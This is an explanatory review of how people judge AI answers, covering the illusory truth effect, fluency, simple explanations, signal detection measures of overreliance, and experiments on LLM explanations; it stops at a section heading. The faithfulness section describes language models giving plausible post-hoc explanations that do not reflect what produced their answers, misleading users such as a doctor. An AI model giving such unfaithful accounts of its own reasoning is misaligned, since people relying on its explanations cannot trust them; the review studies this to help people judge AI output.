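# How people judge AI explanations and answers: familiarity, plausibility and supporting evidence

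## What it means to accept an AI answer, and how acceptance is measured

Large language models are computer systems that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary prose. Chatbots that run on them usually give a reason along with the answer, and many add links to web pages, but the answer can still be wrong. Readers have to decide whether to use it, often without the time or training to check it. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on how people make that decision.

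Suppose a man who takes pravastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, asks a chatbot whether he can keep drinking grapefruit juice. The chatbot tells him to give it up. It explains fluently that grapefruit blocks a gut enzyme that breaks down statins, so the drug builds up in the blood and can damage muscle. Below the explanation are links to a hospital's advice page and a journal article. The answer is wrong, but nothing on the screen shows that. The explanation is correct for simvastatin, a closely related drug, but the body clears pravastatin mostly by other routes, so the juice has little effect on it.

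The man is a judge, in the sense of a person who decides whether an AI answer or explanation is correct or good enough to use. Acceptance means judging the answer correct, or choosing to act on it. If he pours the juice down the sink he has accepted a wrong answer, which researchers call overreliance. (Turning down a right answer is a mistake too, and any fair measure of judgement has to count both.)

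### What "familiar" can mean

Familiarity is recognition or ease that comes from earlier contact with a claim, a wording or a kind of explanation. Someone who reads that statins and grapefruit don't mix may have heard the claim years ago. If not, the wording may still resemble the medicine leaflets he has read, or he may know the type of explanation from other drugs, in which something blocks an enzyme and the drug builds up. Familiarity overlaps with processing fluency, which is how easy a statement feels to read and understand, but clear type and short words make even an unfamiliar statement fluent. The best-known result in this area is the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones.

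A pharmacist who reads the same answer is "familiar with" statins in a different sense. She has topic knowledge, meaning knowledge that lets a judge check an answer. She knows which statins depend on the enzyme, so she accepts the explanation for simvastatin and rejects it for pravastatin. The man accepts both because he feels he has heard it all before, and a wrong answer made of common claims in standard wording can feel as familiar as a right one. Topic knowledge therefore helps a judge catch errors, while familiarity may raise acceptance of any answer. Someone who mostly hears true things has some reason to believe what they have heard before, but familiarity doesn't help them catch an error that sounds true.

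Researchers don't always distinguish between knowing a topic and finding an answer's language familiar. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might solve the problem given more time, or could not solve it. They call this rating "familiarity", but it measures self-reported topic knowledge. They later speculate that a model's step-by-step reasoning persuades people because it contains "familiar problem-solving language". When an answer is wrong, one would expect topic knowledge to make people less likely to accept it and familiar language to make them more likely to.

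### Explaining the answer and explaining the model

The enzyme explanation uses facts about grapefruit and drugs to argue that the answer is true, and a reader could check it in a pharmacology textbook. It doesn't show how the chatbot produced the answer. Perhaps the words "statin" and "grapefruit" appear so often near warnings that the model would have produced a warning whatever the drug, and it added the enzyme explanation afterwards.

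Palod and colleagues call an account of the model's own path to its answer a provenance explanation, and a justification that a model generates after the fact a post-hoc explanation. Their experiment shows how easily people take one for the other. One model, DeepSeek R1, produced the answers; a different model, DeepSeek V3, then wrote arguments for them. Those arguments could not be a record of what R1 had done. Yet participants marked 83% of them as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, against 56.5% for R1's actual reasoning traces, the text that R1 generated on the way to each answer. (Whether even such traces describe the model's real computation is in dispute, and the authors doubt it.)

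Plausibility is how well an explanation fits what the person judging it already believes. Faithfulness is whether an explanation describes what actually produced the model's output, which doesn't depend on who is reading. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, define plausibility a little more broadly, as how convincing an explanation appears or how closely it matches human reasoning, and note that it does depend on the reader. Technical vocabulary may convince a layperson where a doctor sees flawed reasoning. The enzyme story is plausible to the man and implausible to the pharmacist, so it would be odd to ask how plausible it is without saying to whom.

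Neither faithfulness nor plausibility makes an answer true. A model can give a wrong answer and faithfully describe the reasoning behind it, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note. For example, "Warnings about statins and grapefruit are very common" might be a faithful explanation of the chatbot's advice but a bad reason to follow it. Researchers worry more about explanations that are convincing but have little to do with what drove the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of themselves are plausible by default because of how developers train the models, and that most evaluations also reward plausibility. It gives the example of a doctor who acts on a clinical system's unfaithful explanation without checking further.

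Researchers also use "faithfulness" in a second sense. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness to the model's reasoning from faithfulness to the user's input. People who study AI fabrications often mean the latter. A summary that adds nothing to the document it summarises is faithful to the input, whatever happened inside the model.

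People judging an AI explanation can rarely assess its faithfulness. They can weigh its argument, but only the part they are shown. The man saw only the case for giving up the juice. A two-sided explanation, which gives arguments for and against the answer, might have mentioned that some statins barely depend on the enzyme, and he would at least have known what to look up.

### A link and what is behind it

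Evidence is material outside the answer that bears on whether it is true, such as a source passage or data. A citation is a pointer to evidence. It may be valid, irrelevant or invented, and the judge may never open it. Suppose both of the man's links lead to careful pages about simvastatin. Just seeing the links reassures him, but if he reads the pages, he might notice that they concern another drug. The links could therefore raise or lower his acceptance of a wrong answer, so the effect of adding sources in an experiment can depend on whether participants open them.

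### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Asking people whether they rely on an AI system is the simplest way to find out, but their answers match their behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own trust and willingness to rely on a system correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = .425, accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Ratings were higher among participants who used the AI's explanations more in their decisions and lower among those who used the underlying evidence more. These are correlations, so reading the evidence may have made people warier, or wary people may have been more likely to read it.

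Researchers can instead measure agreement, the share of the AI's answers that judges accept. Agreement measures behaviour, but it combines right and wrong answers. If it rises from 60% to 75% after a change to the display, judges may have recognised more of the right answers, or they may have become more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. A rise in agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether their judgement improved.

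Accuracy, the share of a judge's own decisions that are correct, is an imperfect measure of how well people judge AI answers because it also depends on how often the AI is right. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time will score 90% without checking any of them.

An experiment on used-car prices shows how a rise in accuracy can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people decide whether asking prices were reasonable, with AI advice that was right in 75% of cases by design. Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with a written explanation for each verdict. Accuracy was 61.8% with the barest display and 66.9% with the fullest. One could easily report this as better judgement, but people with the fullest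 display accepted more of both the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) and the wrong advice (64.6% against 56.2%). Their accuracy rose because most of the advice was right. If only half had been right and people had accepted it at the same rates, accuracy would have been almost the same with both displays.

### Separating discrimination from willingness

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for measuring a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from their overall tendency to say yes. It came out of statistics and the study of perception in the early 1950s, when the typical question was whether a listener had heard a faint tone. When the theory is applied to AI answers, each answer gives the judge some sense of how right it is. That sense is noisy, but right answers score higher on average than wrong ones if the judge can tell them apart at all. The judge says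 yes whenever the sense of rightness passes some threshold.

Let H be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z is the inverse normal function: it turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first quantity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is discrimination, or how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. It is the distance between the average right answer and the average wrong answer on the judge's inner scale, and a value of 0 means that the judge can't tell them apart. The second, c, is the acceptance threshold: how readily the judge accepts any answer, right or wrong. It is 0 when the threshold sits midway between the two averages, and lower values mean readier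 acceptance. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in c, which turns its meaning round.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) shows how percentage correct can mislead, using two imaginary people who try to recognise faces from a list. The first says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones. The second says "old" to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. Both have a d′ of 2.0, so their memory is equally good, but the second is much readier to say "old", with c at −1 instead of 0. With equal numbers of old and new faces, they score 84% and 74% correct, and most people would conclude from those scores that the first has the better memory.

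In an invented example, a judge accepts 80% of an AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. After the designers change the display, perhaps by adding a fluent explanation, the same judge accepts 90% of right answers and 57% of wrong ones. Before the change, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.09, and c is −½(0.84 − 0.25), or about −0.29. After the change, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.57) is 0.18, so d′ is about 1.11 and c is about −0.73.

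| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 40% | 57% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −0.29 | −0.73 |
| Agreement, if half the AI's answers are right | 60% | 73.5% |
| Accuracy, if half the AI's answers are right | 70% | 66.5% |
| Agreement, if three quarters are right | 70% | 82% |
| Accuracy, if three quarters are right | 75% | 78% |

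The judge has become more willing to accept the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Agreement with the AI rises whether the AI is right half the time or three quarters of the time. The judge's accuracy falls in the first case and rises in the second, even though the judge behaves the same way in both.

The car-price figures show a similar pattern. Applying the formulas to the acceptance rates of Mishra and colleagues gives a d′ of about 0.31 with the barest display and 0.38 with the fullest, while c drops from about −0.31 to −0.56. Discrimination was poor throughout and hardly changed. The evidence for a rise in acceptance is weaker for wrong advice than for right advice, because only a quarter of the trials had wrong advice and the differences among the four displays on those trials could have been due to chance. Still, nothing in the data suggests that people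 got better at spotting the errors.

H and F also depend on which decisions are counted. Someone who had already reached the AI's conclusion will agree with it without having been influenced by it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) therefore looked only at cases where people's own judgement conflicted with the AI's, using ten datasets from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People switched to the AI's view in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a c of about +0.63, which means they were reluctant to switch. The car buyers look too willing to accept the AI's answers and these people look too reluctant, but part of that contrast arises because the car study counts prior agreement as acceptance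 and this one excludes it.

The formulas assume that the sense of rightness follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers, with the same spread in each. If that is false, d′ will shift with the judge's willingness to accept answers. The formulas also fail when a judge accepts all the right answers or none of the wrong ones, because z is then infinite. This happens often in short experiments, such as the one in which Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the usual corrections, such as adding 0.5 to each count of accepted answers and 1 to each total, or pooling several people's answers. With so few trials, the result for any one person is still rough.

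A fall in c is also easy to over-interpret. The theory measures a judge's threshold from the midpoint between right and wrong answers, so c falls by the same amount whether the judge lowers their standards or keeps the same standards while every answer, right or wrong, comes to feel a little truer.

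## How repetition and easy reading make a statement seem true

Repetition can make a statement feel truer without giving anyone a new reason to believe it. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) recounts how Hasher and colleagues demonstrated this in 1977. They had college students rate 60 plausible statements for truth across three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"; it is a rodent). In the later sessions, half the statements were repeats and half were new. Ratings of the repeated statements rose from session to session. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, note that ratings rose as much for false statements as for true ones.

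In most later experiments, researchers don't mention truth until the end. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, ran a typical version online with 567 British adults. In the exposure phase, people sorted 64 statements into topics, such as geography or sports, which made them read each statement without asking whether it was true. Later, they rated a mixture of repeated and new statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). The researchers had tested the statements on other people and kept the ones those people were most unsure about, such as "The area between the eyebrows is called the Glabella". Each statement was repeated for some participants and new for others, so differences between the statements couldn't explain the result. Researchers measure the effect as the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones. Immediately after the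 exposure phase, the averages were 4.80 and 4.12, a gap of 0.68 points.

Participants rate repeated and new statements in the same list, which can help to show whether repetition makes statements feel truer or participants have lowered their standards. The acceptance threshold alone can't distinguish the two. If participants had become more generous overall, they would have rated the new statements higher too, and there would have been no gap between repeated and new ones. However, they might still have applied a lower standard to statements they recognised. Repetition raises ratings of true and false statements about equally, so it makes people more willing to accept a statement but no better at telling true from false.

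The effect depends heavily on what people do when they first see a claim. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the usual effect when people first just read claims about products. When people judged the truth of the claims on first reading, they later rated repeated and new claims as equally true. Hasher's students also judged truth from the start, yet they showed the effect. This may be because their sessions were two weeks apart, and the protection from an early truth judgement seems to wear off after about two days.

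### How large the effect is

The best current estimate of how much repetition raises truth ratings comes from Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), who pooled 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. The effect was g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which means repetition raised ratings by a little over a third of a standard deviation, a measure of their typical spread. They found no reliable difference between true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33).

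That estimate includes a correction for publication bias. Ye and colleagues found fewer small studies with weak or negative results than expected, which suggests that some were never published. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies of the effect reported a statistically significant result, a suspiciously high rate. The correction uses how results vary with precision across studies to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

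The previous meta-analysis, by Dechêne and colleagues (2010), covered 51 studies and made no formal correction of this kind. It found an effect of 0.50 (0.43 to 0.57) for the usual comparison between repeated and new statements, and 0.39 (0.30 to 0.49) for ratings of the same statements before and after repetition. In *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) criticised the meta-analysis because 23 of the 51 studies gave no standard deviations, so Dechêne and colleagues had to fill them in from the other studies. They concluded that the older papers reported too little for a valid meta-analysis of the whole field.

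Of the 366 results Ye and colleagues analyzed, 136 lacked standard deviations, so they had to estimate them. They reran the analysis with the lowest and highest plausible values and got average effects between 0.35 and 0.44, so the missing numbers probably don't matter much. The effect varies so widely between experiments, though, that the average is a poor guide to any particular one. It was 0.42 when the first task had nothing to do with truth and 0.10 when people judged truth straight away. For news headlines it was only 0.17.

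### More exposures and longer delays

Hassan and Barber tested how seeing a statement many times affects how true it seems. Participants saw trivia statements for four seconds at a time and rated how interesting each one was. A week later they rated the same statements, mixed with new ones, from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). In the first experiment, 51 participants saw a statement up to 9 times, and in the second, 57 participants saw one up to 27 times.

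| Earlier exposures | Average truth rating, first experiment | Average truth rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, one exposure raised the average rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 together added 0.61. A logarithmic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, fitted the ratings better than a straight line. Beyond nine exposures, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. All the statements were true, so the experiments don't directly show how belief in a falsehood grows with heavy repetition. However, repetition has had equal effects on true and false statements elsewhere, which suggests a similar curve.

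Repetition can also weaken belief in a claim. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which readers saw the same claim about microcredit up to seven times in one newspaper interview. The repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief again.

The effect of repetition shrinks with time. In the study by Henderson and colleagues, participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale immediately after exposure, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Ratings of new statements stayed between 4.12 and 4.14 throughout. The gap after a month was small but still statistically significant.

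Neither meta-analysis found this steady decline, but most of their evidence on timing comes from comparing different studies, and studies with different delays usually also use different statements and tasks. Henderson and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they followed the same people and used the same procedure throughout. However, their participants had read the statements only once before the test, and the effect may fade more slowly for claims that people encounter repeatedly.

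### How much people differ

In the same study, 85% of participants gave repeated statements higher truth ratings on average across the four sessions. The others may have been immune to the effect of repetition, or their ratings may have been noisy. Telling the two apart requires a reliable measure of the effect in each person, which many experiments don't provide.

Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, reanalysed 32 studies to see how well they measured individuals. They compared the spread of true effects between people with the random scatter in one person's ratings. The ratio of the two, γ, ranged from 0.03 to 0.81 with a median of 0.41. If each person rates L repeated statements and L new ones, the reliability of the measured effect is

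ρ = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

where 1 means that a repeat of the experiment would rank people in exactly the same order and 0 means that the ranking is pure noise. At the median γ, someone who rates 16 statements of each kind gives a reliability of about 0.57. Reaching 0.75 would take about 36 of each. The median expected reliability across the studies was 0.62.

Studies disagree about which traits make people more susceptible to the effect. One group of large studies found that cognitive ability, a preference for intuition over deliberation and a need for firm answers made no difference, but another study found that the last two did. Unreliable measures hide real correlations, and Zajdler and Schnuerch suspect that poor measurement explains much of the disagreement. It is still unclear whether careful thinkers are less affected.

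### Competing explanations

Most psychologists attribute the effect to processing fluency. People find a sentence easier to read the second time, and they take the ease as a sign of truth because the two often go together in daily life. If so, anything else that makes reading or listening easier should also raise belief. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which people rated statements as truer when the font was easy to read or the speech was easy to understand. On this account, a chatbot's polished sentences should make a claim slightly more believable, even to someone who has never seen it before. Ye and colleagues report that researchers have also reversed the effect by teaching participants to associate ease with falsehood, which suggests that people learn to associate ease with truth and can learn a different association.

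A simpler explanation is that people believe a statement because they recognize it, or think they do. Both accounts predict that the effect will fade as memory fades. The source dissociation account predicts that the effect will grow, because people remember a statement but forget where they met it, and come to attribute it to some outside source more credible than a list in an experiment. The gap shrank over a month, which counts against source dissociation as the main explanation.

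Henderson and colleagues found that the effect of repetition was strongest a few minutes after the first reading, when participants were most likely to notice the repetition. This is also some evidence against a common refinement of the fluency account, in which people discount the feeling of ease if they know why a sentence feels easy. If they did, the effect should be weakest when the repetition is most obvious.

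Referential theory explains the effect of repetition through links between ideas in memory. Someone who reads that the zipper was invented in Norway connects "zipper" with "Norway", and a second reading strengthens the connection. The more coherently the ideas are linked, the truer the statement seems. The theory predicts that repetition will help a reworded statement if its meaning stays the same, but not a statement that links the same ideas in a conflicting way. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 for reworded statements and 0.36 for exact repeats, but the difference was not reliable because only 16 results used rewording. There is no sign in these results that people need to see the same words twice.

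Rewording a repeated statement can't decide between fluency and referential theory, because a familiar idea may be easier to process in any wording. Hassan and Barber treat the two theories as parts of one explanation, in which coherent links in memory make a statement easier to process. Both theories also fit the results of their experiments, in which truth ratings rose by smaller amounts as repetitions increased.

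The effect of repetition may not be specific to truth. People also like things more, or think them more important, after repeated contact, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* points out that most experiments measure only truth ratings, so their results don't show whether repetition changes beliefs in particular or raises ratings of many kinds.

### Belief despite knowledge

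Experiments published by Lisa Fazio and colleagues in 2015 suggest that repetition can make a false statement seem true even to people who know the right answer. The encyclopedia article *Illusory truth effect* gives an example: after repeatedly encountering the statement that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots, some participants came to believe it, although they could correctly answer a question about what the skirt is called. The researchers proposed that fluency can dominate knowledge, so that people don't use what they know to reject a statement. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) revisits this model.

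Repetition can affect even absurd statements, but its effect on them is limited. In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook tested statements ranging from the obviously true to the obviously false, such as "The Earth is a perfect square". The experiment had 503 participants and 80 statements, according to Scientific American's *I Heard It Before, So It Must Be True*. Other studies have failed to find a reliable effect for extreme falsehoods. In one study that did find an effect, covered by the British Psychological Society, participants rated statements from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). Repetition made implausible statements seem less false on average, but the ratings stayed well below zero, so participants were generally still far from convinced. Ratings moved towards belief for 53% of participants,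 didn't change for 19% and moved the other way for 28%.

Strong opinions give no more protection against the effect of repetition than knowledge of trivia does, at least in the experiments Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) report in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*. They showed Americans claims typical of climate scientists and of climate sceptics, mixed with claims about the weather, for eight seconds each. Fifteen minutes later, participants rated the truth of these and new claims on a six-point scale, scored so that 6 meant definitely true. The main analyses included only people who endorsed climate science, 47 in the first experiment and 110 in the second.

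In the second experiment, participants gave sceptical claims an average truth rating of 3.18 when new and 3.78 when repeated, which moved them from the "false" half of the scale to the "true" half. Ratings for claims that agreed with climate science rose from 3.70 to 4.56. A sceptical claim that participants had read once before therefore seemed about as true to them as a new claim from their own side. The 36 people most alarmed about climate change gave repeated sceptical claims an average of 3.50 and new ones 2.97, but the size of that difference is uncertain because the group was so small.

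In the first experiment, half the claims that sounded sceptical were true, so rating one higher wasn't always a mistake. The experiments show that repetition can push ratings against a person's existing views, but not that it changed anyone's mind about climate change.

Knowledge seems to help when people use it. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which people who checked statements for accuracy as they first read them showed a smaller effect, provided they knew the relevant facts. For example, someone who reads that the leopard is the fastest land animal and stops to ask whether that is true will probably think of the cheetah.

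People may mistake familiarity for knowledge. PsyPost's *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along?* describes experiments in which participants were more likely to say they had already known a statement if the researchers had shown it to them earlier. When asked where they had learned it, very few changed their minds. Studies that measure topic knowledge by asking people what they know may therefore count some familiarity as knowledge.

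### Trivia with nothing to check it against

Nearly all of this research uses short, isolated statements. Of the 366 results that Ye and colleagues pooled, 309 came from what they call standard statements, mostly trivia and general knowledge, and only 43 came from headlines. Pillai and Fazio add that the studies typically repeat claims word for word and without a specific source. In real life, people often encounter the same claim in different wordings. Researchers also choose statements that few participants can judge, which gives repetition the best chance of having an effect. A patient asking about a drug, by contrast, may have symptoms or a doctor's advice to help judge the answer.

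Participants usually have no evidence to hand, and researchers try to keep them from finding any. Hassan and Barber told people not to look anything up, and Jiang and colleagues excluded 46 people across their two experiments for doing so. These rules make sense in a study of memory, but they limit the results to people who can't or don't check a claim. The results don't show whether the effect of repetition persists when people see evidence, although clear signs at first reading that a statement is false can cancel or even reverse it.

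No published experiment appears to have tested repetition with statements taken from an AI system's answers. The nearest work uses language models as participants. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) reports the same repetition experiment on people and on GPT-3, an early large language model, and *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* studies repetition in social media users simulated by language models. Such experiments can measure how repetition changes a model's ratings, but not how people respond when a chatbot tells them something they have heard before.

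Existing findings don't establish how strongly people would respond to repeated claims from a chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot a question wants to know the answer and may judge its truth while reading, which would weaken the effect of seeing the claim again later. Someone who skims the answer is more like the participants who only read their statements, and those participants showed one of the largest effects. People also return to the same chatbot, whereas most experiments use anonymous lists of statements. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) indicates that repetition can increase trust in the source of a statement as well as belief in the statement. If that holds for chatbots, a person who keeps getting the same wrong answer could come to trust the chatbot more because of it.

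## Why explanations that fit existing beliefs are preferred

Unlike the bare claims used in repetition experiments, an AI answer usually comes with an explanation, which readers can also like or dislike. People tend to prefer explanations that are simple, cover many facts and agree with what they already believe. An explanation can have all three qualities and still be false, although each has some connection with truth.

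### Simple causes and probable ones

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, studied the preference for simple explanations using invented diseases on an alien planet, so that participants could rely little on medical knowledge. An alien called Treda has two symptoms. One disease always causes both, and two other diseases cause one each. Participants chose the "most satisfying" explanation. In the first experiment, 96% of participants who did not know how common the diseases were chose the single disease. This choice is sensible because catching one disease is usually more likely than catching two.

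In the second experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, with different numbers for each of eight groups of 18. One group read that 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 268 and 280 had the other two. The chance that an alien has the single disease is 50/750, or about 6.7%. If the other two diseases occur independently, the chance of having both is 268/750 × 280/750, or about 13.3%, which makes the pair twice as likely. Across all eight groups, 71% of participants chose the single disease, and more than a third still did in the most extreme group, where the pair was ten times as likely.

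Fewer participants chose the single disease as the pair became more likely, so they hadn't ignored the numbers. Let R be the chance of the single disease divided by the chance of the pair, and p the share of people who chose the single disease. If choices had matched the odds, p/(1 − p) would have equalled R, but it was closer to 4R. With R at one half, about 67% of people would choose the single disease, instead of the 33% that would match the odds. The participants behaved as if the simple explanation had started out about four times as likely as the complex one (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6).

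Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason. On a separate problem that required the same kind of multiplication, 69% got the right answer, and those who did were not reliably more likely to choose the pair of diseases. About half of all participants justified their choice by saying it was more probable, including some who had chosen the less probable explanation, so simplicity had apparently influenced what they thought was probable.

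Simplicity also influenced how participants remembered the evidence. In a third experiment, they saw aliens test positive or negative for each disease, chose an explanation for Treda's symptoms and then estimated how common each disease was. Those who had chosen a simple but unlikely explanation systematically overestimated how common its cause was.

Participants in these experiments judged which explanation was satisfying, which isn't quite the same as judging which was true, and they had to work out the combined probability themselves. Lombrozo's fourth experiment found that people can overcome their preference for simplicity when the numbers make it obvious that the complex explanation is more likely. Simplicity seems to matter most when probabilities are missing or hard to work out, as they often are for someone reading a chatbot's explanation.

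People also do not always prefer the simpler explanation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults in which the preference for simplicity was strongest for problems like Treda's, where either one cause or two could explain two independent effects. The preference was modest when either one cause or two causes together could produce a single effect, and it reversed under another causal arrangement. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, point out that simple explanations often fit the data less well than complex ones, so preferring complexity can also be reasonable.

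Generality, meaning how many facts one explanation covers, is hard to separate from simplicity and probability. Lombrozo describes a 1993 study about a woman called Cheryl, who felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one in which she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. Pregnancy covers all three facts with one cause, but participants also estimated that it was more likely, so they may have been judging probability rather than generality or simplicity.

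### Explaining a claim and naming it

Derek Koehler reviewed experiments in 1991 and concluded that people become more confident in a claim after they explain why it might be true, or simply imagine that it is. He suggested that people have to treat a claim as true for a while to explain it, and then keep looking at the evidence as if it were true. Following a chatbot's explanation step by step is similar, but reading an explanation takes less effort than inventing one, so the effect may be weaker.

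Explaining can also make people less confident in their understanding. A slide presentation by Sloman describes experiments in which people gave causal explanations of policies such as a national flat tax or a cap-and-trade scheme for pollution. Afterwards, they felt they understood the policies less well. Giving reasons did not have this effect. Explaining a claim may make it more convincing when an explanation comes easily, but make people less sure of themselves when they get stuck. People who read a chatbot's explanation don't have to produce their own, so they may never get stuck.

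The source of an explanation probably matters as well. Tešić and Hahn (2023) argue that people judge an explanation by both its content and the reliability of whoever offers it. This makes it harder to tell how much of an explanation's effect comes from its content.

Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) discuss the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means a power to cause sleep. The label seems to explain nothing, but they note that its existence could be a sign that it refers to something real.

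In *Explaining without Information*, Hemmatian and Sloman tested whether people prefer "entrenched" labels, which are labels their community already uses. In the first two experiments, participants rated explanations with unentrenched labels as less comprehensive and less natural, even when the label only named the thing being explained. Two further experiments found the same effect with labels coined by groups of expert discoverers. Most participants in those experiments could not report that common use had affected their ratings.

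Hemmatian and Sloman report that their later experiments ruled out familiarity as the explanation for this result. They think people rely on common labels because a community that has a word for something often knows something useful about it. The habit then extends to cases where the word adds no information. If a chatbot tells the man with the pravastatin that grapefruit affects his drug because of a "food–drug interaction", it has only renamed the claim. He may still find the term reassuring, since doctors and pharmacists use it. Language models learn from what people have written, so they probably use entrenched labels most of the time.

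### Belief bias in tests of AI explanations

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its statements are believable instead of by its logic. For example, the argument "If all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly" is logically valid, but people call it invalid more often than the same argument with cats in place of birds. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) showed that this bias can distort the results of experiments on AI explanations.

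Researchers often test an explanation by asking people to predict what a model will do, on the assumption that correct predictions show some understanding of the model. But if the model is usually right, people can also predict its answers by answering the questions themselves. An explanation method can then appear to work even though people have learned nothing from it.

González and colleagues therefore tested people on a good model and a deliberately bad one. Both were versions of BERT, an early language model, and both answered questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. The good model was right about 75% of the time and the bad one about 15%. The bad model had learned to select the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. When asked in which year a river flooded, for example, it would look for the word "flooded".

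The 123 participants, recruited online, guessed which words the model would select and then saw its actual selection before the next question. Some also saw the ten words that had most influenced the model, according to one of two methods. Plain gradients measure how much the model's output would change if each word of the input changed slightly. Integrated gradients add up such measurements along a path from a blank input to the real one.

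| Highlights shown | Correct predictions, good model | Correct predictions, bad model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |

Without highlights, people correctly predicted the good model's answers almost three times as often as the bad model's. For the bad model, they predicted the true answer 48% of the time, even though they had repeatedly seen the model answer differently. Both kinds of highlights improved predictions a great deal. Integrated gradients helped more with the good model and plain gradients helped more with the bad one, so a researcher who had tested only the good model would have concluded that integrated gradients were the better method.

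A similar problem appeared with the good model when the researchers added sentences that mislead models but not people to the passages. Participants who saw plain gradients were still partly answering the question themselves, as their guesses matched the true answer more often (60%) than the model's actual output (49%).

Another 48 people looked at highlights from two models and decided which model would perform better in real use. When one model was good and the other bad, they chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers replaced the bad model with a mediocre one, accuracy was still 85% with plain gradients but fell to 52% with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing. Half of the comments on integrated gradients were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared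 with about 15% for plain gradients.

That complaint is hard to interpret because words that look irrelevant to a reader may be the ones that influenced the model. González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients were the more faithful method. If they were, people rejected an accurate account of the model because it didn't look like good reasoning.

The participants were crowd workers, who earn more per hour if they work fast, and time pressure strengthens belief bias. Experts might have made better use of the highlights. The models were also tiny by present standards, but the flaw in the test doesn't depend on model size. It probably gets worse as models improve, because people can then predict more of the answers from their own knowledge. One remedy is to use fictional topics, as Lombrozo did. Some researchers, for example, have asked people to judge a system that recommends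 recipes and medicines to aliens.

### Highlights that look human

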